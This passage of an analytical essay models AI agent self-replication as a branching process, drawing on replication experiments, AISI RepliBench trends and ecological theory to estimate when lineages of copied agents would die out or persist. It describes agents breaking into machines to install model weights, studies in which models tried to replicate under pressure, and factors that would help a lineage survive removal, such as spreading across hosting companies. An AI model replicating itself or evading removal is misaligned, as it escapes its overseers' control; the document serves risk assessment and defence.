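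Most failures came after the break-in. At the third step, the agent gained control of the target in 96 per cent of the runs without refusals but produced a working copy in only 6 per cent. Claude Opus 4, an older model, gained control every time but produced only two working copies in 36 runs. An agent that rented a server legally would avoid the break-in but would still have to get the copy working. This stage is not always this hard. In an earlier test by Pan and colleagues, cited by Air and colleagues, a smaller Qwen model with direct access to the second machine succeeded 70 per cent of the time.

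An attempt that the model refuses produces no copy, so refusals affect the calculation. If the third-step refusals continued on every retry, p would be 1.4 per cent instead of 6 per cent. Refusal rates ranged from zero to 78 per cent across the experiments, so no single correction applies to all of them.

#### When the founder is stronger than its copies

The 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 refers to installing copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, not of Claude itself. The Claude and GPT agents used Qwen because their own models run on their companies' servers and they had no access to the weights. In a lineage that began this way, the first agent would be much more capable than its descendants.

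Suppose the founder has p = 81 per cent, its descendants have p = 6 per cent, and all of them have r = 4 per cent. Each descendant's lineage dies out with probability 4/6, or 67 per cent. The founder leaves about 20 copies on average, which reduces the risk for the whole lineage to 13 per cent. If r is 10 per cent, the founder still leaves about eight copies on average, but each of those leaves only 0.6 on average, and the lineage is certain to die out. A strong founder is like many ordinary founders in that it improves the lineage's odds of avoiding extinction only if its descendants leave more than one copy each on average.

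### Are agents getting better at it?

Air and colleagues ran the same first step with older models. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of the runs it did not refuse, Opus 4.5 in 16 per cent and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81 per cent. GPT-5 succeeded in none of its 47 runs and GPT-5.1 in none of its 85, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 per cent. Among the open-weight models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B failed in all 25 runs, while its successor of the same size succeeded in 4 of 31.

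Three releases per company are too few to extrapolate from, but they show a clear trend, and developers have since released stronger models. Progress in open-weight models matters most, because only those models could pass on their own weights.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar rise in a broader set of tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 uses 11 of the 20 tasks in RepliBench. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. AISI's list of blog posts includes no later update.

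RepliBench tests the parts of self-replication separately, so the 60 per cent is not p. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four successive stages would pass all four only 13 per cent of the time. AISI therefore argues that failure on these tasks is good evidence that a model cannot replicate itself, but that success does not prove it can.

Some RepliBench results also include retries. In one cited by Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a more than 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. If all attempts had the same, independent chance of success, 7 per cent per attempt would be enough to exceed 50 per cent over ten.

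The strongest models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, which involve obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install themselves on a machine and to keep their access to it. Air and colleagues' results show a similar weakness in installation. Losing access may be the more serious problem for a lineage, because an instance that loses its machine stops making copies. Models could therefore improve greatly at the early stages and still have a mean offspring number below one. The report concluded ten months ago that models were then unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

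### How long an instance would have to last

At p = 6 per cent, an instance must average about 17 attempts before ruin to replace itself. At 19 per cent, it needs about five, and at 33 per cent, three. If the refusals at the third step count as failures, it needs about 70.

A lineage has a good chance of lasting only if each instance does more than replace itself on average. At p = 6 per cent, the lineage's chance of dying out is 83 per cent if an instance makes 20 attempts on average, 50 per cent if it makes 33, and 10 per cent if it makes 167.

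Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If failed attempts also take an hour, 17 attempts take less than a day, and an instance that lasted 11 days, the median in Mandiant's figures, could make 264. On these numbers, a lineage looks easy to sustain, because an instance would replace itself even if p were only about 0.4 per cent, far below every measured rate except zero.

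But neither number transfers well to the open internet. The 11-day figure comes from human intruders, and the success rates come from undefended machines. Real targets have firewalls, limits on repeated requests and software that looks for intruders. These defences lower p and raise r, and both changes reduce the ratio. If they cut p from 6 to 0.6 per cent and limited an instance to 50 attempts on average, the mean offspring number would be 0.3.

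Nobody seems to have measured r for agents on the open internet yet. Air and colleagues measured success, and most of their runs began from saved states, so an attempt that wrecked its own instance had no lasting effect. The AISI tests took place in closed environments, with simulated outside services where possible. Public accounts of the 2026 incidents give dates of discovery and removal, but no rate of loss per attempt. Without r, nobody can calculate whether any current agent is above the threshold, even if they know its p exactly.

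### What the sceptics say

Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, judged autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly on the grounds that no existing model could find and exploit weaknesses in other systems well enough. The Palisade results and the attack on Hugging Face have made that reason outdated.

Rohlf's account of earlier self-spreading programs has held up better. Until the 2010s, worms could reach a large share of the internet's computers within hours. They became less common as companies fixed weaknesses faster, detection improved and the internet's computers became less alike. Attackers also came to prefer quieter methods. All but the last of these changes slowed the copying of worms or sped up their removal, and they would affect AI agents too. But Rohlf notes that worms remained possible, and mentions WannaCry and NotPetya as later examples.

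Other sceptics point to the size of the models. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Jeff Watkins, a consultant, who said that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to replicate itself. The article adds that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious.

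This argument is good for the largest models but weaker for small open-weight ones. Qwen3.6-27B needed only one graphics processor but produced working copies more often than Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which needed two. The two models ran in different surrounding programs, so the comparison does not show that smaller is better, but size was clearly not what limited the larger one. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI. They concede that few machines on the internet have suitable processors, and that the main obstacle is probably finding ones an agent could reach and break into.

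The agents in the Palisade tests also copied a model only because the researchers told them to. An agent that never tries to replicate has p = 0, whatever its abilities, and the evidence on whether agents would try is mixed. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, but they also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure.

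Watkins considers criminals who use AI agents a more realistic concern than an agent that spreads by itself. A human operator would supply the instruction to copy and could start a new founder whenever a lineage died out. With p = 5 per cent and r = 4 per cent, ten founders have an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one lasting lineage, whether the operator launches them together or one after another. With unlimited launches, one lineage would eventually last. If p is below r, however, every launch ends in extinction.

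## What changes when copies fail together or work together?

The odds for lineages so far assume that every instance succeeds or fails independently of the others. This is unlikely for copies of one agent, which have so much in common that a single event could destroy many of them. Copies can also help one another, which might give a large group abilities that a single instance lacks.

Suppose ten instances each have a 4 per cent chance of ruin per round. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all ten in the same round is about one in 100 trillion. If a tenth of each instance's risk comes from an event that destroys every instance at once, that chance rises to 0.4 per cent, even though each instance's total risk is still 4 per cent.

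| What the copies share | How one failure can reach them all |
|---|---|
| Weights | The same situation tends to lead every copy into the same mistake |
| A wallet | One leaked key or bad payment leaves none of them able to pay |
| A hosting company | One account closure or change of rules stops them all |
| Software | One faulty update or security flaw affects every machine |
| A recognisable signature | Defenders who have analysed one copy can search for the others |

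Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of one model usually agree, but nobody seems to have measured how often copies of an agent are ruined together.

If copies share a signature, defenders who capture and analyse one may be able to find the rest, so each new copy can put the whole lineage at greater risk. Suppose defenders have a 0.1 per cent chance per round of capturing and analysing any given instance. A lone instance would last 1,000 rounds on average, but the first capture in a lineage of 100 would come after about ten.

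### Good and bad periods

Smith and Wilkinson (1969), in *On Branching Processes in Random Environments*, studied lineages whose conditions vary at random from one generation to the next, with all members of a generation facing the same conditions. If the mean offspring numbers in successive generations are m₁, m₂ and so on, the expected size after n generations under those conditions is

m₁ × m₂ × … × m_n

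The logarithm of this product is the sum of the logarithms, so the average logarithm of m determines whether the product grows or shrinks in the long run. Smith and Wilkinson proved that extinction is certain if this average is zero or negative. If it is positive, the lineage has some chance of lasting forever, provided that conditions in which almost no instance leaves a copy are rare enough. *On Branching Processes with Random Environments* (Athreya and Karlin, 1971) developed the theory further.

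Suppose an instance leaves 2 copies on average in a good period and 0.4 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. The overall average is 1.2 copies, so the expected size of the lineage grows by 20 per cent per period. But a good period and a bad one together multiply the lineage by 2 × 0.4, or 0.8. The average logarithm of the growth factor is (ln 2 + ln 0.4)/2, or about −0.11, and because this is negative, the lineage is certain to die out.

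The expected size grows only because a few very lucky lineages become enormous. After 100 periods, the expected size across all lineages is about 83 million, but for a lineage with exactly 50 good periods it is about 0.00001. A lineage needs at least 57 good periods in 100 to have an expected size of one or more, and the chance of that is about 10 per cent. Over 1,000 periods, the chance of ending with an expected size of one or more is less than one in 100,000.

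Bad periods do much less harm when instances don't all go through them together. Suppose good and bad periods are equally common. Every instance leaves two copies in a good period, while in a bad one it leaves two with probability 20 per cent and otherwise none. If each instance had its own good and bad periods, it would leave two copies 60 per cent of the time and none 40 per cent of the time. The probability s that the lineage dies out would then be the smallest solution of s = 0.4 + 0.6s², which is 2/3. The lineage would have a one in three chance of lasting forever, compared with no chance when all instances share the same periods.

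*Branching Random Walks in Space-Time Random Environment* (Comets and Yoshida, 2009) analyses an intermediate case where individuals move around a grid and conditions vary by place as well as time. It shows that such a population can sometimes survive even when it would certainly die out if every place had the same conditions. An agent could likewise gain from spreading its copies over several hosting companies, but the copies would still share the same weights.

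A positive average logarithm does not guarantee survival either, as Keiding (1974) points out in *Extinction and exponential growth in random environments*. *Sudden extinction of a critical branching process in random environment* (2008) examines lineages whose average logarithm is exactly zero. If their conditions vary wildly enough, extinction typically comes in a single very bad period, even though the population was exponentially large just before it.

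### Catastrophes

*Markov branching processes with disasters* (Hermann and Pfaffelhuber, 2018) models a growing population hit by events that strike everyone at once and kill each individual with the same probability. If the events always kill everyone, extinction is certain, no matter how fast the population grows. For example, if a lineage has a 0.1 per cent chance per round of losing its only hosting company, it has at most a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 rounds, or about a week at ten minutes per round.

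If some instances survive each catastrophe, the lineage can last only if

growth rate > catastrophe rate × ln(1/share that survives)

A lineage with p = 5 per cent and r = 4 per cent grows by 1 per cent per round. If catastrophes spare 10 per cent of instances, they must be more than about 230 rounds apart on average for the lineage to have a chance of lasting. If they spare only 1 per cent, the gap must be more than about 460 rounds. Defenders therefore do about as well by removing 90 per cent of the instances every day and a half as by removing 99 per cent every three days.

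Catastrophes also reduce the benefit of starting with several founders. Suppose a catastrophe strikes every 1,000 rounds on average and spares 10 per cent of instances. By Hermann and Pfaffelhuber's formula, the chance that one founder's lineage dies out rises from 80 to 85 per cent, while the chance that ten founders' lineages all die out rises from 11 to 26 per cent. If catastrophes struck each lineage separately, the chance for ten founders would rise to only 19 per cent.

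Using a second hosting company would help the lineage last longer. If each company had an independent 0.1 per cent chance per round of removing all the copies it hosts, and the surviving copies needed 100 rounds to replace them, the lineage would last about six weeks on average instead of one. Adding a thousand copies at the original company would not help, because the same removal would delete them too.

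### Limited hosts and faster defenders

A shortage of suitable machines would limit the size of a lineage. If the number of instances is capped, even a lineage whose members fail independently will eventually die out, because at some point they will all fail before any can make a new copy. But this may take an extremely long time.

*Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes* (Lande, 1993) calculates how long animal populations with a maximum size last before going extinct. If a population tends to grow and its members die independently, its average survival time increases almost exponentially with the maximum size. If all its members share good and bad conditions, or catastrophes strike, the time increases only as a power of the maximum size.

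The table shows results from Lande's formulas for lineages that start at their maximum size and have a mean growth rate of 1 per cent per round. In the middle column, instances fail independently, with p = 5 per cent and r = 4 per cent. In the last column, all variation is shared, and the lineage's growth rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points per round. Each round takes ten minutes.

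| Maximum instances | Average survival, independent failures | Average survival, shared conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 years | 2 months |
| 100 | 320,000 years | 4 months |
| 200 | 700 trillion years | 9 months |

Doubling the number of hosts increases survival time enormously when failures are independent, but here it only about doubles it when failures are shared. Lande also found that a modest population can last a long time despite shared shocks if its long-run growth rate is well above zero. A lineage that makes copies much faster than it loses them would therefore last longer than the last column suggests.

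Defenders may also respond faster as a lineage grows. Zou, Gong and Towsley modelled the Code Red worm, which spread across the internet in July 2001. In their model, internet providers and users take countermeasures during the outbreak, and the worm's traffic causes congestion that slows its spread.

A similar response could limit a lineage of agents even when hosts are plentiful. Suppose p is 5 per cent, while r is 4 per cent plus 0.01 percentage points for every running instance. At 100 instances r equals p, so the lineage would stop growing and stay at around that size, where a shared shock could end it.

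### A population threshold from cooperation

Cooperation could have the opposite effect and make a large population safer than a small one. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, model a population of agents that break into computers to run more agents. They begin with agents that work separately:

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

In a population of N agents, each attempt takes an average time τ and succeeds with probability q. Each success adds κ agents on average, while the population loses a share μ of its members during each period τ. The population grows if q is above μ/κ. When κ is 1, this is the earlier condition that p must exceed r. The critical success rate does not depend on N, so it is the same for a thousand agents as for ten.

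If the agents make one joint attempt instead, their chance of success may depend on how many there are. Crawley and Tanaka write this chance as p(N) and assume that a success adds κN agents. The population then grows if p(N) is above μ/κ.

To find a form for p(N), they treat an attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions. Each further level multiplies the number of paths, and so the work, by a constant factor. Each level also turns a constant share of the remaining failures into successes. If N agents do N times as much useful work as one, then

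p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate that evaluators measured with N_ref agents, and β is the "collaboration gain". Every doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to the critical success rate, p_crit = μ/κ, gives the threshold:

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, the population needs a 20 per cent success rate to grow, and β is 0.035. The threshold is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. The next table assumes κ is 1 and μ is 20 per cent.

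| Agents | Joint success rate | Expected change per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −10% |
| 100 | 16% | −4% |
| 463 | 20% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22% | +2% |
| 10,000 | 28% | +8% |

Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. An evaluator who tested 16 agents would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that a population of 1,000 of the same agents would shrink too.

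A single unreliable agent would gain little from this effect. In the example, the formula gives one agent a success rate of 0.8 per cent, so its lineage would almost certainly die out long before it reached 463 members. The threshold matters more to organisations that already run many agents. Crawley and Tanaka cite OpenAI, which used about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can work together without permission.

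The threshold could also make removal easier. If defenders destroy 90 per cent of a population of 4,000, the remaining 400 are below the threshold and would be expected to decline. Independent copies with p above r, however, could grow back from even one survivor.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not claim that current populations are near a threshold. The figure of 463 is very sensitive to the inputs. The last three rows of this table come from their paper, and the others follow from their formula.

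| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| No change | 463 |
| Collaboration gain of 0.025 | 1,780 |
| Collaboration gain of 0.069 | 88 |
| 16 agents succeed 15% of the time | 90 |
| The population needs a 30% success rate | 21,000 |
| Useful work grows as N^0.72 | 1,714 |
| Useful work levels off on a scale of 1,500 agents | 550 |
| Useful work falls beyond 1,500 agents | 761, with decline again above 2,610 |

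**Constant losses.** The model assumes that defenders remove the same share of agents however many there are. The threshold is sensitive to this assumption because p(N) rises by only about two percentage points per doubling in the example. If κ is 1 and losses start at 20 per cent with 16 agents and rise by one percentage point per doubling, the threshold increases from 463 to about 30,000. If they rise by three points, losses always exceed gains, so there is no threshold. Larger groups could instead lose a smaller share of their members, for instance by restarting those that crash, which would lower the threshold.

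Adding κN agents after each success, a gain proportional to the population N, makes sense if one discovery gives every agent a way to start others, as a flaw in widely used software might. If the discovery gives access to only one group of 16 machines, a success adds at most 16 agents. In that case, a population that loses 20 per cent of its members per attempt cannot stay above 80 on average, even if every attempt succeeds.

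Crawley and Tanaka consider the possibility that copies of one model explore the same paths and get stuck in the same places, so that a thousand of them do much less than a thousand times the useful work of one. If work levels off as in the table, a population needs a collaboration gain of at least about 0.026 to grow. If work falls in large groups, the minimum is about 0.033, just under the 0.035 in the example.

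The formula also implies that a large enough group will succeed at almost anything. But if 85 per cent of attempts are impossible for any number of agents, the group's chance of success, p(N), can never exceed 15 per cent, and a population that needs 20 per cent to maintain its size will always shrink.

The growth equation tracks the expected population, which can overstate how well a typical population does when agents make one joint attempt and all succeed or fail together. With κ = 1 and μ = 20 per cent, a success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure by 0.8. At a 20 per cent success rate the expected population stays constant, but the average logarithm of the multiplier is −0.06, so a typical population shrinks by about 6 per cent per attempt.

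The average logarithm reaches zero at a success rate of 27.5 per cent, which takes about 7,800 agents. Populations of between 463 and 7,800 agents would grow on average but typically shrink, like the lineage with 2 and 0.4 copies. This range is much narrower if each attempt changes the population less. With κ = 0.1 and μ = 2 per cent, its upper end is about 615 agents.

### Measurements that would settle the question

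Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's published results for very small groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The fitted collaboration gain was between 0.025 and 0.069 on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and between 0.113 and 0.328 on difficult web searches. Many different curves can fit results from three group sizes, and agents did not have to set up more agents in either test. Crawley and Tanaka also cite a study in which success at reproducing software rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024.

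They propose testing gradually larger populations in controlled environments before anyone deploys agents on that scale, and repeating the tests for every new generation of models. The most important measurement is how often groups of different sizes manage to add working agents. If this rate levels off below μ/κ, there is no threshold.

Detecting a small collaboration gain would take many runs. If β is 0.035, doubling the group from 16 to 32 agents raises the success rate from 10 to 12.2 per cent. An evaluator would need about 3,300 runs at each size for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Comparing 16 agents with 256 would take only about 270 runs at each size, because the success rate would be expected to rise from 10 to 18 per cent. However, the 256-agent runs would need nearly 70,000 agents in total.

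Evaluators would also have to measure, at several population sizes, how many agents each success adds and how many the population loses. Losses are harder to measure because evaluators can simulate defenders in a laboratory but cannot know how quickly real companies would respond.

The timing of losses matters as well as their average. An evaluator who recorded only average losses could not tell a population that loses 20 per cent of its agents in every interval from one that loses all of them in every fifth interval, which cannot survive. Dion and Esty (1979), in *Estimation Problems in Branching Processes with Random Environments*, show how to estimate both the mean offspring number and the average of its logarithm from data, with confidence intervals.
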